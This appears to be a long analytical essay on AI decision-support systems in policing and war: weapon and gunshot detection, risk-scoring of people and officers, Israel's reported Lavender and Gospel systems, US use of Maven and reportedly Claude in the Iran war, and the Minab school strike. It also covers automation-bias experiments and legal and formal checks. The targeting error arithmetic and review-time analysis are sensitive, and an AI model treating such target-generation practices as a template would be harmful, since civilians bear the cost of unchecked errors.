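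On 20 October 2025, the software flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times. Omnilert issued the alert at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

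Allen and three friends sued in November 2026. According to *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), their complaint describes eight officers running towards them, several with guns drawn. The officers handcuffed and searched all four and found no weapon. One officer allegedly thanked them for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

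The reviewers did their job within two minutes, but harm resulted from how the messages were communicated. The Baltimore Banner reported that fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened the video on a phone and enlarged the image, which could push the cancellation message out of sight. She noticed the message only after the police had cleared the grounds. An evaluation of only the software or only the reviewers would have missed this failure.

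The lawsuit also claims that the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. If it often gave figures that high, they can't have meant what a layperson would assume, since so few alerts needed the police. Matthews cautions against the lawsuit's other claim, that more than 99% of the alerts were false, because some involved replicas or objects that deserved a closer look.

The detector also looks for visible guns, whereas the goal is to stop shootings. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in 17 seconds, killing another student and then himself. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports that Omnilert was running, but no camera using the software had a view of the gun. Even an alert at the first shot would have left responders only 17 seconds to intervene.

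These systems do find some guns. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a district whose system identified six real firearms, and Baltimore County officials say Omnilert has helped to prevent "bad outcomes". But Undark found little or no empirical evidence that AI detection has prevented a shooting in a real school. To judge whether finding six guns is a good result, we would need to know how many of them would have been fired, and how many times the system triggered an armed response to a harmless object such as an umbrella.

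### Gunshot detection

ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects and locates gunfire, has produced much better evidence. American police use it in more than 180 cities, according to its maker, SoundThinking. It is trained to identify sounds that resemble gunshots. Several of its possible benefits don't depend on catching the shooter. For example, an officer who arrives early can drive a wounded person to hospital.

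Police have to respond to the alerts, which can delay their response to other emergencies. *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2026) used ShotSpotter's staggered rollout across Chicago's police districts to measure its effect on emergency calls unrelated to gunfire. Dispatchers took 22% longer to send officers to those calls, officers arrived 13% later, and the probability of an arrest fell by 9%. An earlier draft, *The Effect of ShotSpotter Technology on Police Response Times* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2023), put the number of ShotSpotter dispatches in Chicago at about 70 a day. The system was bought to help people with gunshot wounds, but it may have delayed help to people with other injuries, such as stab wounds. The figures don't measure whether anyone died as a result.

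The results of gunshot detection in Detroit depend heavily on the outcome measured. *The Trade-Offs of Gunshot Detection Technology* compared areas that got the system in March 2021 with areas that got it in October 2022. Gunshot-related calls for service rose by 322%, and the share of cases that police solved did not change significantly. Violent crime fell by 6.5% and nonviolent crime rose by 8.5%, but both changes were only weakly significant (p < 0.10). According to the abstract, the technology reduces violent crime. The evidence that it increases nonviolent crime meets the same standard, and I would not accept either conclusion without another study.

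Two other researchers, Tian An Wong and Divya Ramjee, asked Detroit's police for the outcomes of 5,853 alerts from the first deployment. They told The Conversation (2026) that 2 alerts had led to an arrest and 798 to a recovered firearm. Wong warns against measuring success by arrests, because what matters is whether the arrests reduced gun violence. Ramjee calls the evidence that ShotSpotter saves gunshot victims' lives "inconclusive at best". Some studies suggest that victims reach hospital sooner, but researchers have not shown that fewer die.

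A study of Columbia, South Carolina, is more favourable. Boehme, Olson and colleagues (2025), in *Shootings, seizures, and speed*, found that police in the covered areas seized more guns and that non-fatal shootings declined relative to comparison areas. They found no corresponding change in fatal shootings, but these are rare in a mid-sized city, so the study could easily have missed a modest fall.

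VerBruggen's (2025) review for the Manhattan Institute notes that most studies of gunshot detection fail to find less crime or more solved cases, but many have margins of error too wide to rule out a small but worthwhile benefit. *ShotSpotter hastens police response but has little impact on arrests, audit finds* (Burdelski, 2025) reports that an audit by Pittsburgh's controller found faster responses to shootings but no significant fall in gun incidents. Response time, the proxy, therefore improved in Pittsburgh, but no one has shown that the system achieved the goal of reducing gun violence there.

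Chicago has since stopped using ShotSpotter, and a brief analysis by the University of Chicago Justice Project in May 2026 reported that responses to urgent calls were 4.2 minutes faster and violent crime had declined. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) disputes that these figures vindicate the decision. SoundThinking has an obvious interest in the matter, but *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* soundly objects that the analysis did not account for seasonal changes in crime. Shootings also fell in cities that kept the system, including Detroit.

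### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Chicago's police had earlier used a model to assess people rather than sounds. In a 2013 pilot, they listed the 426 people it rated most at risk of gun violence and gave the names to local commanders for preventive action. The aim was to stop shootings, and people on the list could in principle have received a job offer or help from a social worker.

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared people on the list with similar people who were not. Those on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggest that some officers may have used the list to find leads on shootings that had already happened.

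A list meant to protect people from violence thus seems to have worked partly as a list of suspects. Using it this way can also start a feedback loop. If officers look first at listed people after each shooting, those people are arrested more often, and a later model that uses arrests will rate them as even riskier. We can't tell from the study how many of the extra arrests were mistaken, and some may have caught actual shooters.

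The police later scored hundreds of thousands of people, then abandoned the programme in November 2019. In an advisory the following January, Chicago's inspector general criticised the scores as unreliable and objected that arrests that had not led to convictions could count against people.

### Models that score officers

The same methods can be applied to police officers. Many American departments have early intervention systems that flag officers for counselling or retraining. Traditional versions use thresholds, such as three uses of force in six months, so they tend to flag officers who work nights in violent districts.

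In *Identifying Police Officers at Risk of Adverse Events*, Carton, Helsby and colleagues (2016) built a machine-learning alternative with the police of Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina. On past data, it correctly flagged about 12% more of the officers who went on to have an adverse incident than the existing system did, and it raised about 32% fewer false flags. An unnecessary flag leads to an awkward meeting with a supervisor, which is much less harmful than a false flag from a weapon detector, so a department can tolerate more false flags here.

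The label is still an institution's record. An officer who hurts people too frightened to complain will look safe, and supervisors who watch a flagged officer more closely will find more to record. Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig (2024) tested part of this worry in *Predicting Police Misconduct*. They concluded that the risk they measured was not just due to measurement error or how active an officer was. A count of past complaints was less accurate than machine learning but cheaper to use.

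Predicting which officers will have incidents doesn't prevent the incidents. In *How many complaints against police officers can be abated by incapacitating a few "bad apples"?*, Chalfin and Kaplan (2021) used such predictions to simulate replacing the riskiest 10% of Chicago's officers with officers of middling risk. They estimated that even this drastic change would have reduced use of force by only 4% to 6% over ten years, because most force came from officers the model would not have picked out. Killings are rarer than complaints, so preventing them by removing a few officers would be even harder.

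### Lavender, Gospel and "Where's Daddy?"

Public knowledge of Israel's targeting systems in Gaza comes largely from unnamed sources. For *‘Lavender’*, published by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham (2024) relied on six intelligence officers who, as Common Dreams notes, had served in the war and worked with these systems. Wolf (2025) uses the account as an illustration in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* but stresses that its factual basis is disputed.

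In that account, Lavender gave most residents of Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Anyone above a threshold became a proposed target. An operator then checked only that the person was male, on the reasoning that neither group had any known female operatives. This check would remove every woman flagged by mistake but none of the men flagged by mistake.

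One source quoted in Longreads (2024) said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". The army reportedly knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. *Israel's lethal AI* (Nover) puts the number of potential targets at 37,000, so a 10% error rate would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked, not counting anyone who lived with them. One person could review all 37,000 in about five 40-hour weeks at 20 seconds each, while spending ten minutes on each would take about three years.

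The 10% figure may be too high or too low. According to Abraham, it came from a manual check of several hundred randomly chosen names. If the sample had 300 names, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 13%. The checkers presumably relied on Israeli intelligence files, so they would have missed mistakes in those files. An average also doesn't show how the error rate changes with the threshold. Suppose that 4% of the 10,000 highest-rated people were errors. Then about 12% of the 27,000 people added by lowering the threshold would have to be errors for the whole list to average 10%.

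Even a perfectly accurate membership score would not determine whom the army could lawfully attack. Wolf distinguishes between deciding that a class of people are lawful targets, classifying a particular person as one of them, and later finding that person. A mistake at any of these stages can kill civilians. In 1999, for example, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it mistook the embassy for another building.

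A program called "Where's Daddy?" reportedly located listed men by tracking them and alerting operators when they reached home. The proxy here conflicts directly with the aim of sparing civilians, because a program that locates men most reliably when they go home will tend to produce attacks when their families are there too. Abraham's sources also described a limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking militant, which would have allowed many of those attacks.

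Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposed buildings as targets instead of people. An earlier +972 report, cited by The Conversation, said it produced targets "almost automatically". The number of targets doesn't show how much each building mattered or who was inside, but it is a tempting measure of success because the system's users can count targets every day. None of the reports gives an error rate for Gospel or for "Where's Daddy?".

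The Israeli military rejects much of this. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether a person is one, and that the system in question was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported its position that computer-driven information is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions. Wolf also reports Israel's argument that critics should look at the whole targeting process, in which staff verify targets as they would without AI.

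That argument would matter a great deal if the evidence supported it. Suppose Lavender marked 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and later checks caught 90 of the errors without rejecting anyone else. Only 10 of the remaining 910 would be errors, or about 1%. If the account of 20-second reviews is right, such thorough checking is hard to believe. But neither the sources nor the military have published records that would let an outsider count the remaining errors, and neither has compared the civilian deaths with those that would have occurred under slower, manual targeting.

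### Better labels, audits and more than one measure

Developers can sometimes find a label closer to the harm. In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) trained a model on Chicago police records to predict who would be shot, rather than whom the police would arrest. Being shot depends much less on an officer's decision than being arrested does. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 13% were shot within 18 months, about 130 times the rate for the average Chicagoan.

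That is good evidence for the label, though 87% of the 500 did not become victims in that period. The researchers propose using the predictions to offer social services and point to legal and ethical barriers to using them for law enforcement. If the model is wrong about someone, an offer of counselling wastes some money. The paper measures how well the model predicts shootings, not whether anyone prevented one.

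Weapon detection would benefit from finer labels too. ZeroEyes, a competitor of Omnilert, told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 fake and real guns. Grouping them makes sense for detection, since a camera may not be able to tell them apart, but a school needs to know how many were real. Recording whether each alert was for a real gun, a replica or a harmless object would take little work, and would have settled much of the argument over Baltimore County's false alarms.

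Outcome audits trace what happened after each alert, and they have repeatedly uncovered facts that accuracy figures left out. Wong and Ramjee had to file a freedom-of-information request to learn how few of Detroit's early alerts led to an arrest. Detroit's police chief has been quoted as giving two figures for arrests from ShotSpotter in 2025, 78 at one public meeting and 256 at another, and an audit could establish which, if either, is right. In Baltimore County, the inspector general found the design flaw that hid the cancellation, and recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages and train twice a year. The school system accepted the recommendations, but a further audit would be needed to show whether fewer officers now arrive with guns drawn.

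Evaluating a system on several measures makes it harder for the system to look good by improving one number. In Durham, North Carolina, ShotSpotter more than doubled the number of gunshot notifications and cut the median response time by 1.2 minutes. But of the 52 serious incidents checked in the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham’s ShotSpotter Installation*, the system had sent alerts for 26, while people had called 911 about 50. In Chicago, researchers found the delays to other emergencies by looking at calls that ShotSpotter was never meant to affect.

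People also disagree about which outcome to measure. Daniel Lawrence, a researcher at CNA, told Michigan Advance that residents may expect less gun crime, while police departments look for a different benefit. Testing more outcomes also makes a chance finding more likely. If a useless system is tested on 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. Evaluators can reduce this risk by naming the main outcome before they see the data. For a system that sends armed officers to an alert, the outcomes measured should include how often officers drew their guns on someone who turned out to be unarmed.

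## How recommendations change the use of force

A decision-support system affects deaths only through what people do with its output. At Kenwood High School, reviewers cancelled the gun alert within two minutes, and armed officers came anyway. A recommendation can change which cases people act on, how carefully they check each one, and how many they handle.

### Selection, checking and volume

Suppose a program searches 10,000 buildings and shows a commander the 50 that most resemble command posts. The commander will mostly make decisions about those 50. Careful checking can remove bad entries from the list but can't add a safer target that the program ranked 51st. An opinion article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, uses the term "triage trap" for software that determines which options a commander sees.

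Volume matters partly because it affects checking. If a program proposes N targets, a share e of them are mistakes, and reviewers catch a share c of the mistakes, the number of mistaken strikes is

N × e × (1 − c)

Suppose reviewers receive 100 proposed targets a day, of which 5% are mistakes, and they catch 80% of the mistakes. One mistaken strike a day gets through. A new program then proposes 1,000 targets a day. If the error rate and the catch rate stayed the same, there would be 10 mistaken strikes a day. But the same reviewers now have a tenth of the time for each target, and if they catch only 40% of the mistakes, the number rises to 30. If the 900 extra targets are also weaker candidates, with an error rate of 10%, it rises to 57.

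Software that makes fewer mistakes could offset this. Its error rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.17% to get back to one mistaken strike a day with the hurried reviewers.

### Experiments on automation bias

Several researchers have tried to measure how well people catch a machine's mistakes. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 1,000 adults in each of nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, participants did ten test rounds, each giving them 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft with some of its features hidden. In most test rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still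 in testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate varied with people's knowledge and experience of AI. It was about 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. However, the evidence for the decline comes from few people, since three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, participants changed their answers more often after advice from the human analyst than after advice from the AI.

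Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to change their answers when an adviser they believed to be well tested disagreed. To measure automation bias, researchers therefore have to look at what people do when the advice is wrong.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) gave the same test to 236 future officers at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the survey group. Both percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds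 with wrong advice only, the estimated rates are 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for age, sex and other differences.

The cadets changed their answers less often in general, so some of the gap may reflect stubbornness rather than good judgement. But they switched in 8.5% of rounds with a well-tested adviser and only 4.6% with one still in testing, while the public switched at nearly the same rate with both.

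Kahn and colleagues also looked for algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice when it is right. They reported it in about 45% of rounds in both groups, far more often than automation bias. That figure may be misleading, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a right answer after right advice would then count as having rejected the advice. The analysis covers 516 rounds, and 236 cadets with five easy rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine would produce about 524 easy rounds with advice.

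Trusting an automated system too much and trusting it too little have both contributed to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 that killed three people, in which the Patriot system's automated tracking and identification failed and its operators had left it on its automated settings out of habit. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer had correctly identified as civilian.

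The experiments probably understate automation bias in real targeting. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a reviewer of proposed targets starts from the recommendation. The advice was also wrong about half the time, while a real system may nearly always be right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Neither experiment could detect errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. However, the experiments could overstate the bias in one respect, because an officer approving a strike has far more reason to be careful than a participant in an online survey.

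### Adding a less lethal option

A new tool can also change what happens in encounters where nobody uses it. Ariel, Lawes and colleagues tested this with Tasers, which police adopt partly to avoid more serious force (*The “Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect”*, 2019). Between June 2016 and June 2017, they randomly chose 400 frontline City of London police shifts to include an officer with a Taser and compared them with 400 shifts without one.

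Officers who carried Tasers used force 48% more often than officers on shifts without Tasers. Colleagues on the same shifts who didn't carry one used force 19% more often, and the increase across the whole police force was 23%. According to the University of Cambridge, where Ariel works, officers drew a Taser only nine times in the trial's 5,981 incidents and fired it twice. Almost all of the extra force was of other kinds, and the trial defined force broadly enough to include acts as minor as handcuffing.

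Ariel and colleagues attribute the increase to the "weapons effect", in which the sight of a weapon makes people more aggressive. The trial is weaker evidence for this explanation than for the increase itself. Suspects assaulted officers six times on Taser shifts and three times on the others, but a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time if Tasers made no difference. The researchers also note that complaints and injuries to suspects did not rise, which suggests to them that officers weren't starting the trouble. Officers with a Taser in reserve may instead have felt safe enough to grab someone they would otherwise have talked to. Testing the researchers' suggestion that officers carry Tasers out of sight would help separate the two explanations, because hiding the weapon would remove the provocation but not the officer's confidence.

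The result matters for any AI tool that offers a less lethal option, such as dispatch software that recommends sending an officer with a Taser. The new option may increase the use of force overall, even if its designer assumes it will only replace something worse. In London, the deployment looked restrained when only Taser firings were counted, but the count of all force showed that it had backfired. An evaluation of the dispatch software should therefore count every kind of force in every encounter the software could have affected, including those in which nobody followed the recommendation.

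Most British officers don't carry guns, so the trial can't show how many shootings Tasers prevent in a city where officers do. Unlike a Taser, a dispatcher's software isn't visible to suspects, so it could provoke them only indirectly, through the equipment officers bring or the way they approach.

### AI targeting in the war with Iran

The US military has used AI more in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, than in any earlier conflict, according to Lyngaas's May report for CNN, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. The main system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence and presents them to planners. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for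 them.

The evidence about Claude, Anthropic's AI model, comes from less open sources. People familiar with the operations told CNN that Claude and similar tools had sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but nobody has published a list showing how many of those Claude had suggested.

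Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in the spring, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, also said that humans had the final authority over what to attack and when. No public evidence contradicts them. But humans also made every decision in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, and the advice still changed many of their answers. In these statements, neither official said what the people who approved the strikes had checked.

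The volume of strikes is better documented. Cooper's predecessor, retired General Michael Kurilla, said the command had built a system able to attack over a thousand targets every 24 hours. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier case in which 20 people in an Army corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. This large gain in efficiency also means that far fewer people have a chance to notice that something is wrong.

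The War on the Rocks article divides a day by a thousand strikes to get about 86 seconds for each decision, which is not a measured review time. If 50 teams worked in parallel, each would have had 72 minutes per target, and staff can prepare targets before a war begins. The closest thing to a measurement comes from people familiar with the Pentagon's internal review. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports their account that staff in earlier conflicts could take hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven helped staff do much of that work in minutes.

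### The strike on the Minab school

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg reported that more than 150 people were killed, including at least 123 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of an American Tomahawk missile. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that at least one US missile had struck the school and that the administration had not directly accepted blame.

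Most of what is known about the cause comes from Bloomberg's investigation, which drew on more than two dozen current and former US officials who spoke anonymously. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays the main findings. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and that the yard had a football pitch and play markings by 2018. Some intelligence analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. The New York Times reported that targeting officials had used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, so either the reported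 age is approximate or the school was visible and someone missed it.

Bloomberg's sources also described two weaknesses in checking: some Central Command staff expected Maven to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and nobody from the military's civilian harm mitigation teams reviewed the site. Those teams map where civilians are and suggest ways to attack that endanger them less. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* that Hegseth had cut the teams in 2025, although every top commander he polled wanted to keep the programme.

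A separate CNN report complicates the claim about Maven. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* reports that, according to three sources who spoke to CNN, the Pentagon's platform for developing targets did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but staff repeatedly ignored them for "expediency". Any staff who took the absence of a warning as a sign that the data was sound showed automation bias, through an error of omission that the experiments couldn't measure, while any who saw a warning and dismissed it trusted the machine too little. The accounts may describe different people or different software, and both errors could have occurred in the same chain.

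AI's role is therefore still uncertain. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that early speculation about AI was wrong. Six months later, Bloomberg's sources named over-reliance on AI as one cause among several. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because people both failed to update the database and chose to rely on software to catch the error. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* rightly notes that the reporting doesn't show that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. The reporting also doesn't show whether Maven or Claude recommended the school or ranked it highly, or how long anyone spent reviewing it. Planners using paper maps and the same database could have made the same mistake. It is reasonable to infer that slower work would have given them more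 chances to discover the mistake, but nobody has shown that they would have discovered it.

An official explanation could settle some of this. A military investigator submitted findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by the American television station KEYT. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* said that officials planned to withhold the report until after the elections, though the Pentagon maintained that the investigation was still under way. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026) noted that the cause had still not been named. In September, a UN-backed mission had already found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, a finding that doesn't depend on what the software did, as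 Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports.

### Would the proposed remedies work?

Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). People who share this worry have proposed several ways to make human approval more meaningful.

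A minimum review time would stop reviewers from approving a target in the 20 seconds that one source described for Lavender. It would also limit how many targets a force could approve. At 30 minutes each, reviewing 1,000 targets in a day would take 50 reviewers working ten hours each, so a force would need that many reviewers or would have to strike less. For Minab, more time would have helped only if the reviewer had used it to open a recent satellite image or search the system that held the 2019 observations, because the classification in the main database entry was wrong. The experiments give little guidance on how much time people need. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, participants changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often, but those rounds both shortened the time and hid more of the aircraft.

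Requiring specific checks would do more than setting how many minutes a review must take. For example, a force could refuse to list any building without an image from the past month. If CNN's sources are right, the software should also hold back any target with an unanswered alert, because staff in a hurry can ignore an alert that only appears on the screen. But if a third of the database is out of date, the image rule would block a third of the targets just before a war, and commanders would demand a way to override it. The force could allow overrides but require a named officer to sign each one.

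Requiring reasons could mean that the software has to explain its recommendation or that the reviewer has to justify approving it. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that software explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are simplistic or hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. The same research favours designs that make people verify the output independently. A reviewer's reasons help only if they draw on something other than the recommendation. At Minab an officer could have written "listed as a Revolutionary Guards facility" and considered the form complete. A better form would require the officer to state when someone last confirmed what the building was, and what evidence would show that it was civilian.

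Software could look for some of that contrary evidence. The War on the Rocks article proposes using AI as a "red team" that tests each recommendation for legal, ethical and strategic problems. After the strike, Palantir added a tool to Maven that re-examines the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the tool told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies but gave no numbers, so we can't tell how many errors it misses. The tool could also make matters worse, because if it works fairly well, reviewers will have a better excuse to stop checking for themselves. Some of Central Command's staff had reportedly expected Maven to do this job even when it didn't.

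The remaining proposal is to share responsibility among the companies that develop a system, those that integrate it with military data, and the people who use it. The Pentagon's current position is that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible. Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Each position is defensible on its own, but if operators believed that Maven was checking for old data, nobody was checking. Kahn and colleagues add that senior officers can cause over-reliance by writing procedures that tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case blaming the operator would miss the source of the problem.

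Sharing responsibility in general terms could make this worse, since each party could blame the other two. Giving each party a separate duty would be more useful. The developer could be required to publish current error rates. The figures that Air Force Times quotes, 60% accuracy for Maven at identifying objects against 84% for human analysts, come from a 2024 report and are weak evidence about the system used in Iran. The integrator could be required to connect the databases and show the age of every entry, and the user to confirm from a recent source what the building is now. After a strike like the one on Minab, an investigator could then check which parties had failed to carry out their duties.

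## Checks before deployment: legal review, formal proof, testing and benchmarks

The faults behind the Minab strike became known after the missiles had landed. An armed force can also look for faults before it deploys a system. Its lawyers can review the system, its engineers can prove that parts of the software follow their rules, and testers can try it in exercises or simulated wars.

### Legal review of new weapons

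Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers examine a description of the weapon, its intended use and any test results. They check whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

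Passing legal review means that the reviewers found a lawful use for the weapon, sometimes under conditions. It doesn't make any particular attack lawful, since a soldier can still shoot a civilian with an approved rifle. Targeting software is harder to review because its output depends on data that arrive later. Lawyers who approve a program in January can't know whether a database entry will be out of date by June. Developers may also retrain the program every month, so somebody has to decide how large a change requires a new review.

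Lawyers disagree about whether decision-support software needs such a review. On a narrow reading, a program that only informs a commander is not a means of warfare, just as a map is not. If it were, lawyers would also have to review spreadsheets and weather forecasts. On a broader reading, "means or method" covers more than weapons, and a program that selects the 50 buildings a commander considers can affect attacks more than many weapons do. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska argued in 2020 for reviewing such systems.

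The broader reading seems right for software whose output helps determine who or what a force attacks. That would include Lavender's scores but not weather forecasts. Lawyers working for the state that wants the system would still do the review, with no duty to publish their findings.

### Verifying the system as well as the target

Wolf relies instead on the duty to verify targets in Article 57, which applies whether or not the software counts as a weapon. Most earlier writers applied this duty to the operators and asked how much time operators had and how biased they were. Wolf argues that an armed force can also reduce mistakes within the system, and that the law sometimes requires it to.

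Some of the choices he wants forces to check come before the program assesses anybody. The force has to choose how to classify people, such as by having soldiers judge those they meet, having analysts read files, or using a program. If it uses a program, somebody must then choose which features the program will use to identify fighters.

Suppose developers choose frequent changes of phone as one of these features. Among a city's 1,000 fighters, 600 change phones often, and so do 5,000 of its 100,000 civilians. About 11% of the people with this feature are fighters. Then war drives families from their homes. They lose or share their phones, and the number of civilians with the feature rises to 20,000. Fighters now make up about 3% of the people with the feature. An operator who sees only a man's total score can't notice this change, however much time they have. The developers could notice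 it by checking the feature against recent data.

The argument's weak point is that Article 57 addresses only "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which excludes a developer who picked the feature two years earlier. However, a commander who relies on the program can hardly claim to have done everything feasible if nobody has checked it. The military would therefore need to check the program in advance and give the commander the results. Even then, some of the program's targets may be civilians.

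### Proving that a program follows its rules

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property in every situation a model covers, whereas testing tries only some situations. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and two colleagues applied it to ethical rules in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016). Their software agent chooses between plans using its "beliefs" (the information it has stored about the world) and a ranking of ethical principles that people have given it. If every plan breaks some principle, the agent chooses the one with the least serious violations. The researchers used a model checker, a program that works through every course the agent could take, to prove that the agent selects the most ethical plan available according to its beliefs.

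The same method could check a veto in decision-support software. Take the rocket launcher hidden in a yard between houses, and suppose that the program must have this property:

in every possible state, if the program recommends a strike, then people_in_yard = no

The program receives three inputs: whether the target is military, whether people are in the yard, and whether there is a protective emblem. Each can be yes, no or unknown, which gives 27 combinations. The programmer wrote the rule as "withhold the recommendation if people_in_yard = yes". The model checker works through the combinations and finds a violation. When the camera fails, people_in_yard is unknown and the program recommends the strike. The programmer changes the rule to "withhold the recommendation unless people_in_yard = no", and the checker finds no more violations.

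Ordinary tests would have missed this mistake if the camera had never failed during them. The method suits designs such as Arkin's ethical governor, in which people write out the rules.

But the proved property concerns only the program's input, which can be wrong. If a child is behind a wall in the yard and the camera doesn't detect the child, the program recommends the strike and the proof remains correct. Suppose people are in the yard in 100 out of 1,000 cases and the camera misses them in 5 of those 100. Unless another rule prevents it, the verified program will recommend 5 strikes on occupied yards. Engineers can learn how often the camera misses people only by testing it. They can't easily extend the proof to cover these misses, because nobody knows how to define a person in terms of pixels. Researchers can prove narrower facts about image classifiers, such as that a slight change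 in brightness won't alter the label on a particular picture.

A proof is also only as useful as the property that engineers choose. A program that never recommends anything satisfies the property above, so engineers would also need to prove that the program recommends a strike when all the conditions hold. A proof that an agent follows a ranking of principles provides no evidence that the ranking is good.

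### Operational testing

Operational testers give the whole system to trained users, in conditions as close as possible to real ones, and compare the results with answers they already know. A good result supports an estimate of how often the system and its users make mistakes under those conditions, but the estimate may not hold under others. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) notes that Maven's accuracy at identifying tanks was 60% in early tests but dropped to 30% in snowfall.

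Rare mistakes require very large tests. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent tests, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for its error rate is about

3 / n

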